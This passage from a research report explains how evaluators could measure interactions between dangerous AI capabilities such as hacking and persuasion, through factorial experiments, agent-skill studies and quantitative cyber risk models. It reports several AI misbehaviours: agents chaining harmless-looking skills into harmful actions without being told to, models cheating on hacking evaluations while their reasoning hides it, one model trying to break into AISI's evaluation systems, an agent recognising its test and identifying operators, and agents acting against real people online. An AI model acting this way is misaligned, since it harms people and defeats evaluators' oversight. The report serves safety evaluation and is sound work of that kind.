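Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by using a harmless substitute, as Anthropic did when it tested planning with an ordinary protein project. For example, they could ask an agent to run a similar project in which a simulated supplier releases one harmless material only to approved customers. The agent would need scientific knowledge to choose the material, persuasion or hacking to obtain it, and planning to keep the project going. The result would depend heavily on how suspicious the evaluators made the supplier.

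## Measuring the interaction itself

A cyber range measures only R(AB), one of the four values in the interaction formula. To get the other three, evaluators have to run the same attack with only the first capability, with only the second, and with neither. Statisticians call this a factorial experiment and each of the four versions a cell.

AISI has already measured one cell for the supply-chain attack, which GPT-6 Astra completed in 29.2% of simulated runs. A full experiment on hacking and persuasion could look like this:

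| Cell | What the agent can do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Write its own code and message the reviewer from several identities | 29.2% |
| Hacking only | Submit its own code, without comments or extra accounts | Unknown |
| Persuasion only | Message the reviewer, but submit only crude code that the evaluators supply | Unknown |
| Neither | Submit the supplied code without comments | Unknown |

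The supplied code represents what an attacker could get without the model. If evaluators left it out, the rate in the last cell would be zero by design, although real attackers already have some tools.

The model, reviewer, time limit, scoring and instructions would have to be the same in all four cells. To measure capability without propensity, evaluators would have to tell the model to carry out the attack in every cell. They would also have to measure the first cell again, because AISI didn't tell Astra to attack.

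The computing budget is harder to hold constant. An agent that can only hack uses its whole budget on hacking, while an agent with both capabilities has to split the same budget between them. Real attackers also have limited budgets, so this is a fair comparison, but a test with a small budget could miss an interaction that would appear with a larger one.

### Making a capability absent

Evaluators can't switch off a model's skill at persuasion. The easiest substitute is to take away the tools it needs to persuade people, such as an email account. But removing a tool can weaken other capabilities too. An agent uses a terminal to hack, but also to keep notes and check its work, so removing the terminal weakens its planning. An agent may also find another tool for the same purpose. Without an email account, for example, it might use its internet access to post public comments.

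Evaluators can instead leave the tools in place and forbid certain routes, for example by telling the agent not to contact employees, but the result then depends partly on whether the agent obeys. Suppose the true success rates are 0.05 with neither capability, 0.10 with either one and 0.40 with both, so the interaction is 0.25. If agents ignored the rule and used both capabilities in 12% of the single-capability runs, both single-capability success rates would rise to 0.136. If the other two rates were unaffected, the measured interaction would fall to 0.18. Blocking the route in the simulation itself is safer than relying on an instruction.

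A third method is to hold one part of the attack at human level. Evaluators could give the agent a plan written by a novice, but the agent might ignore it and make a better one. If they forced the agent to follow the plan, it couldn't adapt when a step failed, which even a novice can do to some extent.

Evaluators could also replace a step with a random draw. For instance, they could give the agent a working password in 10% of runs, as if it had persuaded an employee that often. This lets them control the level of persuasion precisely. But in a real attack, a successful break-in might make the agent's messages more convincing, whereas the random draw stays at 10% however well the agent hacks. The method therefore removes part of the interaction it is supposed to measure.

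The most direct approach would be to train two versions of a model, one of which never learns the skill. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, though further training might undo it. Filtering persuasion out of a general model would be much harder than filtering data for these specialised scientific models, because ordinary text is full of attempts to persuade.

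With any of these methods, evaluators should check that the capability is really gone. A model's failure on a test is weak evidence of that, because tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Barnett and Thiergart argue.

### Agent skills alone and together

The closest published experiments vary an agent's add-ons and leave the model unchanged. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 150 pairs of these add-ons, called "skills", that look harmless separately. The first skill in each pair can only look things up, and the second can change something. For example, the first might list the devices on a network and the second might change a device's settings. A run counted as a successful attack only if the agent used the second skill to make a harmful change to a target it had found with the first. All runs took place in a simulated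 environment.

They ran each pair five times per condition on nine models. No model completed an attack in the control condition or with only the first skill. The average was 1.4% with only the second skill and 33.6% with both. If we treat the control condition as the cell with neither skill, the interaction for each model is its rate with both skills minus its rate with the second alone:

| Model | Second skill alone | Both skills | Interaction (percentage points) |
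|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | +90.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | +73.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | +46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% | +28.7 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | +25.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | +24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |

The same pairs of skills were strongly superadditive in some models and had almost no interaction in others. The two negative values are probably noise. For Opus 4.5, 1.2% is nine successes in 750 runs. Each pair ran five times, so all nine could have come from two pairs.

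In these runs, the instructions described an ordinary task and didn't ask the agent to combine the skills harmfully. Xie and colleagues also ran a version that told the agent to find a target with one skill and act on it with the other. This raised the average success rate only slightly, to 35.9%, so the models that completed attacks mostly did so without being told to. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was an exception, rising from 30.0% to 41.9%. Opus 4.5 reached only 0.7% even with explicit instructions. Xie and colleagues attribute such low rates to stronger resistance, but a model that tried the attack and failed would also have a low success rate.

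The scoring rule makes a positive interaction almost inevitable whenever a model completes attacks. An agent with only the first skill can't change anything, so its success rate had to be zero. An agent with only the second skill could have made a harmful change to some other target, but that wouldn't have counted. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how often models complete the chain than of whether the chain needs both skills, because its designers had already decided that it does.

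A second test by Xie and colleagues shows that low interaction in one scenario doesn't carry over to another. An agent could install a harmful add-on, with or without an earlier endorsement from a skill that seemed to review security. Opus 4.5 installed it in none of 401 trials without the endorsement and in all 401 with it. The endorsement raised the installation rate from zero to 25% for Opus 4.6 and from zero to 97% for GPT-5.4. This test has only two of the four cells, but the rates in the other two should be close to zero because there would be no harmful add-on to install.

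In a third test, agents decided whether to approve risky requests. They approved 15.7% with unrelated background information, 27.0% with related information, and 34.0% after a skill had given them strongly worded advice that did not authorize the request. But extra information sometimes made agents more careful. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 9.5% to 7.1% with related information. On a subset of 52 cases, agents approved 35.1% of requests with related information alone and 18.4% when a skill reported plain findings.

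### Possible harm and attempted harm

Wang and colleagues separate what a set of skills makes possible from what a model attempts. Their test with a fixed harmful request, described earlier, fills all four cells:

| Installed skills | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Neither | 17 of 18 |
| First only | 12 of 18 |
| Second only | 11 of 18 |
| Both | 11 of 18 |

The interaction is (11 − 12 − 11 + 17) / 18, or about +28 percentage points, yet models complied less often with both skills than with neither. The result is positive because each skill alone reduced compliance by about a third, and adding the other barely reduced it further. Two redundant safeguards would produce the same pattern. A positive interaction can therefore occur even when risk falls, which is another reason to publish all four rates.

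The estimate is also very uncertain, with a standard error of about 20 points. Wang and colleagues pooled three runs from each of six models. The models had no tools and could only agree or refuse in writing, so the skills couldn't have made the harm any easier to carry out.

As a control, they also installed a pair of unrelated skills, and models complied in 12 of 18 runs. This suggests that the drop came from having any skills installed, whatever those skills did. Other factorial experiments could similarly replace a removed tool with a harmless one, so that the agent always has the same number of tools.

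A model can also stop partway through an attempt. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude models real tools and asked them to download and run a harmful program, Haiku 4.5 issued both the download and run commands in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the ninth, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The researchers recorded the commands but didn't check whether they would have worked. Evaluators have to decide in advance whether R means the chance that harm is possible, the chance that a model attempts it, or the chance that the attempt succeeds, because the interaction may differ for each.

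### Why tools and separate models are imperfect stand-ins

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) also tested whole models in combination, and found that a weak model and a strong one together could outperform either alone. On a task that involved writing deliberately flawed code, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. The interaction was therefore about 40 percentage points, assuming that the attacker would never succeed without a model. Combining Mixtral 8x7B, another weak model, with Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate much less, from 25% to 31%. GPT-4 graded the results because experts would have been too expensive. All of these models are now several generations old.

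None of these experiments measures an interaction between two capabilities inside one model. Installing a skill gives an agent access to something, but it doesn't make the underlying model better at hacking or persuasion. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, each model's planning ability was the same in all four cells. The 90 points for DeepSeek-V4 came from giving two permissions to a model with fixed abilities.

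Tools are also either present or absent, whereas capabilities improve by degrees. As in the four-step chain, the size of the interaction depends on which levels one compares. Comparing no access with full access might reveal a huge interaction even if a realistic improvement in a model's hacking ability would add very little.

Two separate models differ in much more than the capability each contributes. They may refuse different requests, so the gain from combining them reflects propensity as well as ability. They also have to pass their work to each other as text, which may lose information, so a single model might do better. But a second model might notice mistakes that the first would repeat, and the pair would then do better. Results from pairs of models could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a single model with both abilities can do.

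These stand-ins are still informative about some real risks, because companies connect agents to many tools and attackers use several models. The experiments measure the right thing for those cases, although in simplified settings.

### How many runs it takes

An interaction is harder to measure than a success rate because it combines the random errors of four cells. If each cell has n independent runs, the standard error of the interaction is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells, where p is a cell's true success rate.

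With the earlier rates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, the interaction is 0.25 and the four values of p(1 − p) add up to 0.4675. The precision then depends on the number of runs like this:

| Runs per cell | Total runs | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.22 | −0.17 to 0.67 |
| 59 | 236 | 0.09 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.07 | 0.12 to 0.38 |

With ten runs per cell, about as many as AISI made with each model on its ranges, researchers often couldn't even tell whether the interaction is positive. They would need 59 runs per cell to have about an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of evidence.

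Smaller interactions take far more runs to detect. If the rate with both capabilities were 0.20 instead of 0.40, the interaction would be only 0.05, and evaluators would need about 1,200 runs per cell for the same 80% chance of detecting it. An interaction that small could still matter if the harm were severe enough.

For attacks that happen entirely on computers, the cost is high but not prohibitive. Help Net Security gives median costs for Zero Energy of $168 per run with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so 400 runs would cost roughly $67,000 or $172,000. These estimates are rough because an agent that has lost a capability may use up its whole budget before failing. The cost would rise much more if the agent had to deceive a human reviewer in each run, since reviewers learn from earlier attempts and evaluators would need to find new reviewers.

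Evaluators can save some runs by assigning more to the most uncertain cells. In the example, the best division of 400 runs is about 150 with both capabilities, 92 with each one alone and 67 with neither. Dividing runs this way gives the same precision as an equal division with about 9% fewer runs. The savings are larger when some rates are close to zero. AISI has published a free tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

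Running the same scenario more times makes the result more precise for that scenario only. An agent might depend heavily on persuasion with one simulated company and hardly at all with another. Xie and colleagues were right to spread their runs over 150 cases instead of running a few cases hundreds of times. They could do 33,750 runs in the main experiment because their simulated tasks were small. Nobody has close to 150 cyber ranges as realistic as Zero Energy, which took five months to build.

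### Which combinations to test

Testing every combination is impractical. The nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed make 36 pairs and 502 combinations of two or more. A full factorial experiment would also test each capability alone and none at all, for a total of 512 cells. At 100 runs per cell and $168 per run, it would cost about $8.6 million for one model in one scenario, and hardly any scenario would use all nine capabilities.

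Testing only pairs takes much less work, but it can miss most of the effect. In the four-step chain, raising each step from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the chance of success by 0.408. The four separate gains account for 5% of this increase and the interactions between pairs for another 21%, so adding them together would predict a gain of only about 0.11. The other 74% appears only when three or four steps improve together. Wang and colleagues also examined only pairs, and they acknowledge that a third skill could create risks that no pair has.

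Starting from a threat is more practical. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends connecting each evaluation to a threat model before building a full set. A complete experiment needs eight cells if the threat pathway relies on three capabilities, and 16 if it relies on four.

A smaller design tests the agent with all its capabilities and then with each one removed in turn, which takes only five cells for four capabilities. In the four-step chain, the agent succeeds 41% of the time with all four improvements and 10% of the time when any one of them is missing, so blocking any single improvement would prevent about three quarters of successful attacks. This design doesn't measure the full interaction, but it shows where a safeguard would help most. If two capabilities can replace each other, removing either one alone may make little difference, so evaluators should also test the agent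 with both removed.

Automatic screening could help choose which combinations to test, at least for tools. Wang and colleagues propose a checker that takes less than a millisecond to compare a new skill with those already installed. Its warnings need human review, since only 5% to 45% of the flagged cases they audited were real risks, depending on the type. These percentages come from only one human auditor, who saw two AI models' verdicts before deciding.

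Any list of scenarios will leave out attacks that nobody has thought of. In July 2026, AISI's agents attacked an open-source project during an exercise about something else. Evaluators could therefore let an agent choose its own route in some runs, within a closed simulation, and then build a factorial experiment around any dangerous combination it finds.

### Cheating

An agent can also succeed without using the capabilities that the test is supposed to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach a goal by a shortcut. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and according to The Next Web's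 *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each is based on 475 runs:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures cover attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and are lower bounds because AISI's automatic monitor may have missed some. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI thinks the details of training also matter.

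Cheating can distort the measured interaction if it raises the success rate more in some cells than in others. For example, if it added 0.05 only when the agent had both capabilities, an interaction of 0.25 would be measured as 0.30. An equal increase in all four cells would cancel out, because the formula adds two of the rates and subtracts the other two.

That kind of bias is likely, because the cell with both capabilities usually has the most tools. The American standards agency NIST warns that flexible tools, such as the ability to run code, give agents many new, unintended ways to solve a task. But cheating could also be more common in the other cells, because removing a capability may make a task nearly impossible, and AISI suspects that such tasks make models more likely to break rules. When one model it tested was given a task that was accidentally impossible, the model ran code on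 an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

Neither an agent's answers about whether it cheated nor its written reasoning is reliable evidence. When asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of its own.

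Evaluators therefore have to check what the agents did. NIST recommends reviewing transcripts with the help of AI tools, because reading them all by hand can take too long. A factorial experiment makes this worse, since it may produce hundreds of transcripts that each cover many hours of work. Evaluators also need to write down which kinds of deception count as part of the attack. For example, they might want to measure whether an agent lies to a simulated employee, but lying to the scoring program would invalidate the run.

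### Recognising the test and keeping it contained

Models may behave differently if they recognise a test, and it is difficult to hide the signs that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI described placing the open-source agent OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

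Suppose a model held back whenever it recognised a test, and this halved its success rate in every cell. The interaction would also halve, from 0.25 to 0.125, but it would still be positive. The result would be more misleading if the model recognised only the test that combines hacking with persuasion. That test needs simulated people, who may be less convincing than simulated computers. If recognising it reduced the success rate in that cell from 0.40 to 0.20 and left the others unchanged, the interaction would appear to be only 0.05.

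More realistic tests would reduce this problem, but they can also be more dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access in the July exercise because a human attacker would have it, and some of them used it against real people. In response, it paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it has since made three changes:

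- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring of evaluations in real time
- a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments

AISI said that this was the first phase of the work, done with support from the NCSC, and that it could now resume most of its evaluations.

These changes affect what an experiment can measure. An agent with less internet access may succeed less often, so evaluators shouldn't combine a cell from before October with three new ones. They would have to run all four cells under the same controls.

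Real-time monitoring could also bias the measurement if staff stop runs that look dangerous. An agent with both hacking and persuasion has more ways to do something alarming, so staff would probably stop its runs most often. If evaluators counted every stopped run as a failure, they would underestimate R(AB) and therefore the interaction. If they discarded those runs, they might lose the most successful attacks. It would be better to report stopped runs separately and calculate the interaction twice, once counting them all as failures and once as successes.

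## Risk models that join separate test results

A factorial experiment measures a combination of capabilities directly, but evaluators need new runs for every combination and every attack. They can instead test each capability separately and calculate how the results combine along a threat pathway. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem, because they couldn't run reactors until they melted down to find out how often that happens. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study divided a serious accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined these estimates into a probability for the whole accident.

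*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides AI risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building sets out the causal steps from a dangerous capability to a harm, and quantification puts numbers on those steps. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that good numbers depend on having a coherent scenario first. Their example is a widely used scoring system for software flaws, which rates a flaw by its own characteristics and largely ignores how likely anyone is to exploit it in a particular place. A model's score on a single-domain evaluation has much the same limitation.

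### Choosing the scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to hacking. They object that developers' current frameworks look at capabilities in isolation and never measure risk itself. Their own model estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack. To classify the attackers, they use a scale from RAND that runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states):

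| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1, an amateur with up to $1,000 | Tricking companies into paying invoices to the wrong account |
| OC2, one to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data for extortion; stealing passwords to sell |
| OC3, about ten experienced people with up to $1 million | Overloading online services; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
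| OC4, a leading hacking institution | Sabotaging a smaller electricity network; sabotaging a larger one |
| OC5, a top-priority unit of a leading state | Stealing secrets from a weapons manufacturer |

Murray and colleagues started with many combinations of attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and removed unrealistic ones, near duplicates and those where they expected AI to add little. This kept the work manageable, but it favours familiar attacks over new ones. If nobody carries out a certain attack today, its baseline is zero, and no multiplier can describe how much risk AI adds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which matters here because an unusual combination of capabilities might make such an attack possible.

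### From one attack to a yearly loss

In the scenario of ransomware against small companies, criminals copy and encrypt a company's data and then demand payment. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics". They left out a tactic if failing at it wouldn't clearly stop the attack, and they treated the preparations as certain to succeed. For the other steps, they estimated the chance of success without useful help from AI:

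| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running the attackers' own programs | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrators' rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other computers | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Controlling the attack from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
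| Encrypting data and blocking recovery | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the best estimates for each step gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The chance would be about 0.1% if every step were at the bottom of its range and about 43% if every step were at the top. The ranges are wide because criminals and victims publish little, especially about failed attacks.

To get the yearly damage, Murray and colleagues multiply this chance by three other factors:

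- 10 criminal groups
- 200 attacks per group each year
- about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, most of it the cost of recovery

The result is 128 successful attacks and about $102 million a year.

Next, the analyst changes the factors that AI affects. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system raised the chance of getting into the network from 60% to 80% and the chance of running the attackers' programs from 50% to 75%. The first improvement alone would add $34 million a year and the second alone would add $51 million. Together they would add $102 million, so the interaction is about $17 million. If the system also let each group attempt twice as many attacks, the yearly damage would reach about $410 million, four times the baseline.

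A risk model can therefore supply all four values in the interaction formula without a factorial experiment. But the analysts assume that every step is necessary, and that assumption alone makes the interaction positive whenever AI helps with two steps. The calculation gives the size of the interaction if the pathway is right, but it doesn't test whether the pathway is right.

Some scenarios also include alternative methods for a single step. Murray and colleagues distinguish cases in which an attacker can try every method from those in which the attacker has time or opportunity for only one. When only one can be tried, being good at a second method helps only if that method is better than the first.

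### How test results and experts enter

Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables with arrows leading to it. The arrows start from an AI system's results on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair). They summarise a system by the hardest task it can complete. From there, arrows lead to the steps of the attack and to the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage.

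There are no data linking a benchmark score to, for example, the chance of moving between computers in a real company, so Murray and colleagues asked experts for estimates. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part. For each factor at each of five levels of difficulty, the specialists gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each specialist made about 50 sets of estimates for one scenario. They then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and estimated everything again.

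Because this took so much work, the human experts covered only ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five imaginary experts. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage. The spread of the results represents the experts' uncertainty.

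### The estimates for current and saturated capabilities

Murray and colleagues ran the network at two levels. "State of the art" meant October 2025, about six months before AISI reported that a model had completed The Last Ones. The best results they used for this level were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. "Saturated" meant a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

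With state-of-the-art AI, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose further at saturation. In some scenarios AI raised expected damage mostly by adding attacks or attackers, and in others mostly by making attacks more successful or more costly. The network's results didn't consistently favour amateurs or experts.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell when attackers used state-of-the-art AI. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues think the fall is also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by removing rare but very costly outcomes.

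Differences between the simulated and human experts' estimates are another reason for caution. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. If estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, multiplying them would give a total about 37 times too low. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, their estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

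The largest increase at the state of the art was in the invoice fraud scenario, which depends heavily on persuasion, but neither benchmark tests persuasion, and they test planning only as far as the hacking tasks require it. The estimate therefore relies on the assumption that a system's hacking score is some indication of how well it deceives people. Murray and colleagues list the lack of a suitable persuasion test as a limitation, and advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions yet.

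They divide an increase among its causes using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could improve. They calculate these on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up. In the illustration above, this would assign about two fifths of the increase to getting into the network and three fifths to running programs, leaving nothing for the interaction. The method shows which factor grew most, but not how much of the damage depends on having both improvements together.

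### When steps succeed or fail together

All of these results depend on how the steps relate to one another. Take two steps that each succeed 30% of the time:

| | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps necessary | 9% | 30% |
| Either step enough | 51% | 30% |

With perfect correlation, the second step works whenever the first one does, so both work 30% of the time. Wrongly assuming independence underestimates the danger when every step is necessary, and overestimates it when any one of several routes would be enough.

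Correlation is likely in practice. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system good at writing malicious programs is probably also good at avoiding detection. Murray and colleagues account for some of this correlation by estimating every step at a given benchmark score. Suppose half of all attackers have a weak AI system that completes each of two steps 10% of the time, and the other half have a strong one that completes each step 50% of the time. The average for each step is 30%, and multiplying the averages gives 9%. But calculating the chance of completing both steps separately for each system gives 1% for the weak one and 25% for the strong one, so the true average is 13%.

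This works only for correlation that the score explains. Two steps might also succeed together because the target is careless about everything. The specialists therefore estimated each step's chance of success assuming the previous step had succeeded. Strictly, they should have assumed that all earlier steps had succeeded. The shortcut is valid only if an attacker can't complete a step without completing every step before it.

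Experts' errors can be correlated too, since someone who overestimates AI at one step will probably overestimate it at others. Each run of the simulation therefore takes all its values from the same expert. If one optimist answers 50% for both steps and one pessimist answers 10%, this again gives an average of 13%, whereas mixing their answers at random would give 9%.

Murray and colleagues concede that their network can estimate the chance of the whole attack but can't be used to calculate arbitrary probabilities about its parts, such as how likely an attacker is to succeed at one step given success at another. If a new test showed that a system was unexpectedly good at one step, evaluators couldn't use the network to update their estimates for the other steps. The network also treats each step as either a success or a failure, so a break-in that leaves evidence behind counts the same as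 a clean one. The researchers assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI system, and they leave out most of what defenders might do in response.

The most important limitation for combined capabilities is that each factor depends on only one benchmark. The network can represent hacking at one step and persuasion at another, but not hacking that makes persuasion more effective at the same step, as when an attacker writes from a colleague's hacked account. To model this interaction, experts would have to estimate each factor for every combination of scores. With five levels on each of two benchmarks, each factor would need 25 estimates instead of five, and the ten factors in the ransomware scenario would need 250 instead of 50. Murray and colleagues suggest asking experts only about the combinations that seem likely to matter.

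### Starting from the system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead of a list of known attacks. It sorts the "aspects" of a system and its surroundings into four groups: capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, affordances (what the system can reach or use) and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors ask how each aspect could cause harm through competence or incompetence, how the aspects interact, and which are bottlenecks.

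In AISI's incident of July 2026, for example, internet access was a bottleneck of this kind. The agent could write malicious code and invent identities, but it could not have contacted the maintainer without a connection. An assessor might have noticed this before the exercise by listing what the agent could reach and considering that alongside its capabilities.

Assessors then trace pathways forward from an aspect to the harms it could lead to, and backward from a harm to the aspects that would make it possible. They follow a workbook, in which they record their assumptions. The result is a report card with a risk band for each group of aspects.

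This approach is better suited to finding combinations that have no precedent, which Murray and colleagues' selection of scenarios tends to exclude. But it gives bands rather than precise probabilities, and subtracting one band from another gives only a very rough estimate of an interaction. This approach could be used to find a pathway, and Murray and colleagues' method to estimate its size.

### Detailed scenarios or wider networks

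In a 2026 paper based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario method of Murray and colleagues with a proposal from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which uses phishing as its case study. They call the proposal the Bayesian network approach, but the hacking model above also uses Bayesian networks, and the two approaches differ instead in what their networks cover.

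The scenario method follows one kind of attack closely, so it is more useful for finding the step where a safeguard would help most. The threshold proposal covers the wider system, including defences, and estimates how likely an AI-enabled threat is to cross a line that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Including defences makes it more realistic in one respect, but a standard Bayesian network can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other, because it can't contain loops. The number of probabilities it needs can also grow very quickly. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes.

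Many of the workshop's participants doubted that the available data justify so much detail. Ten factors have 45 pairs that might be correlated, and each correlation is another uncertain number to estimate. Most current models treat the factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. They expect the field to need several imperfect models instead of one. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most, and that could be enough for a decision. People who developed each approach helped write the comparison, which may explain why it treats the two as complementary.

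With either approach, any list of scenarios leaves some out, so the total is probably a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is acceptable for ranking safeguards, but a developer who wants to show that a system is safe enough to release needs an upper bound.

Both also rely on expert judgement, mostly because existing tests don't measure what the models need. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Skilled forecasters might partly make up for this shortage, although nobody knows how well they would do on such technical questions. Simulated experts are cheap, but they are AI systems estimating the risk from AI systems, and Jackson and colleagues worry that as these systems improve, their answers could become biased or even strategic. Human experts make large errors too. They greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the core sequence in the laboratory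 trial by Hong and colleagues, and AISI's specialists expected Zero Energy to hold out for longer than it did.

Validating the models is even harder. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but there are no records of AI-enabled catastrophes, and the purpose of the models is to prevent them. Analysts can check whether the result changes a lot when they vary an uncertain input, and whether the ranking of the factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, but a model could pass both checks and still be wrong.

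Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend validating parts of a model against experiments, such as randomised trials of uplift. Combinations of capabilities would suit this kind of validation well. Evaluators could measure how well an attack works with neither capability and with each one alone, use a risk model to predict the result with both, and then run the joint test to check the prediction. If the model's predictions held for several different attacks, evaluators would have some reason to trust it for combinations that are too dangerous or expensive to test.

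### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Developers already have a reason to build such models. According to Jackson and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to both model and estimate systemic risks. The modelling requirement, Measure 3.3, applies to providers of the most advanced AI models, which the EU's AI Act classes as having systemic risk. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. This probably leaves each developer to decide whether to model capabilities together or one at a time.

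It is unclear whether any developer's 2026 risk report models a pathway that crosses domains. Anthropic's February report and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra treat hazards separately, though this doesn't rule out a joint model.

A practical obstacle is that hacking has a shared catalogue of attack steps, while weapons, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent. Murray and colleagues suggest linking risk models so that the output of one becomes the input of another. Their example is a model of criminals who steal passwords, followed by a model of the ransomware gangs who buy them. Analysts could link models from different domains in the same way, for example by feeding the chance of deceiving an employee into a model of a network attack. They would have to estimate the network attack's chance of success given that the deception had succeeded. If the same AI system carried out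 both, multiplying their separate average success rates would probably underestimate the risk.
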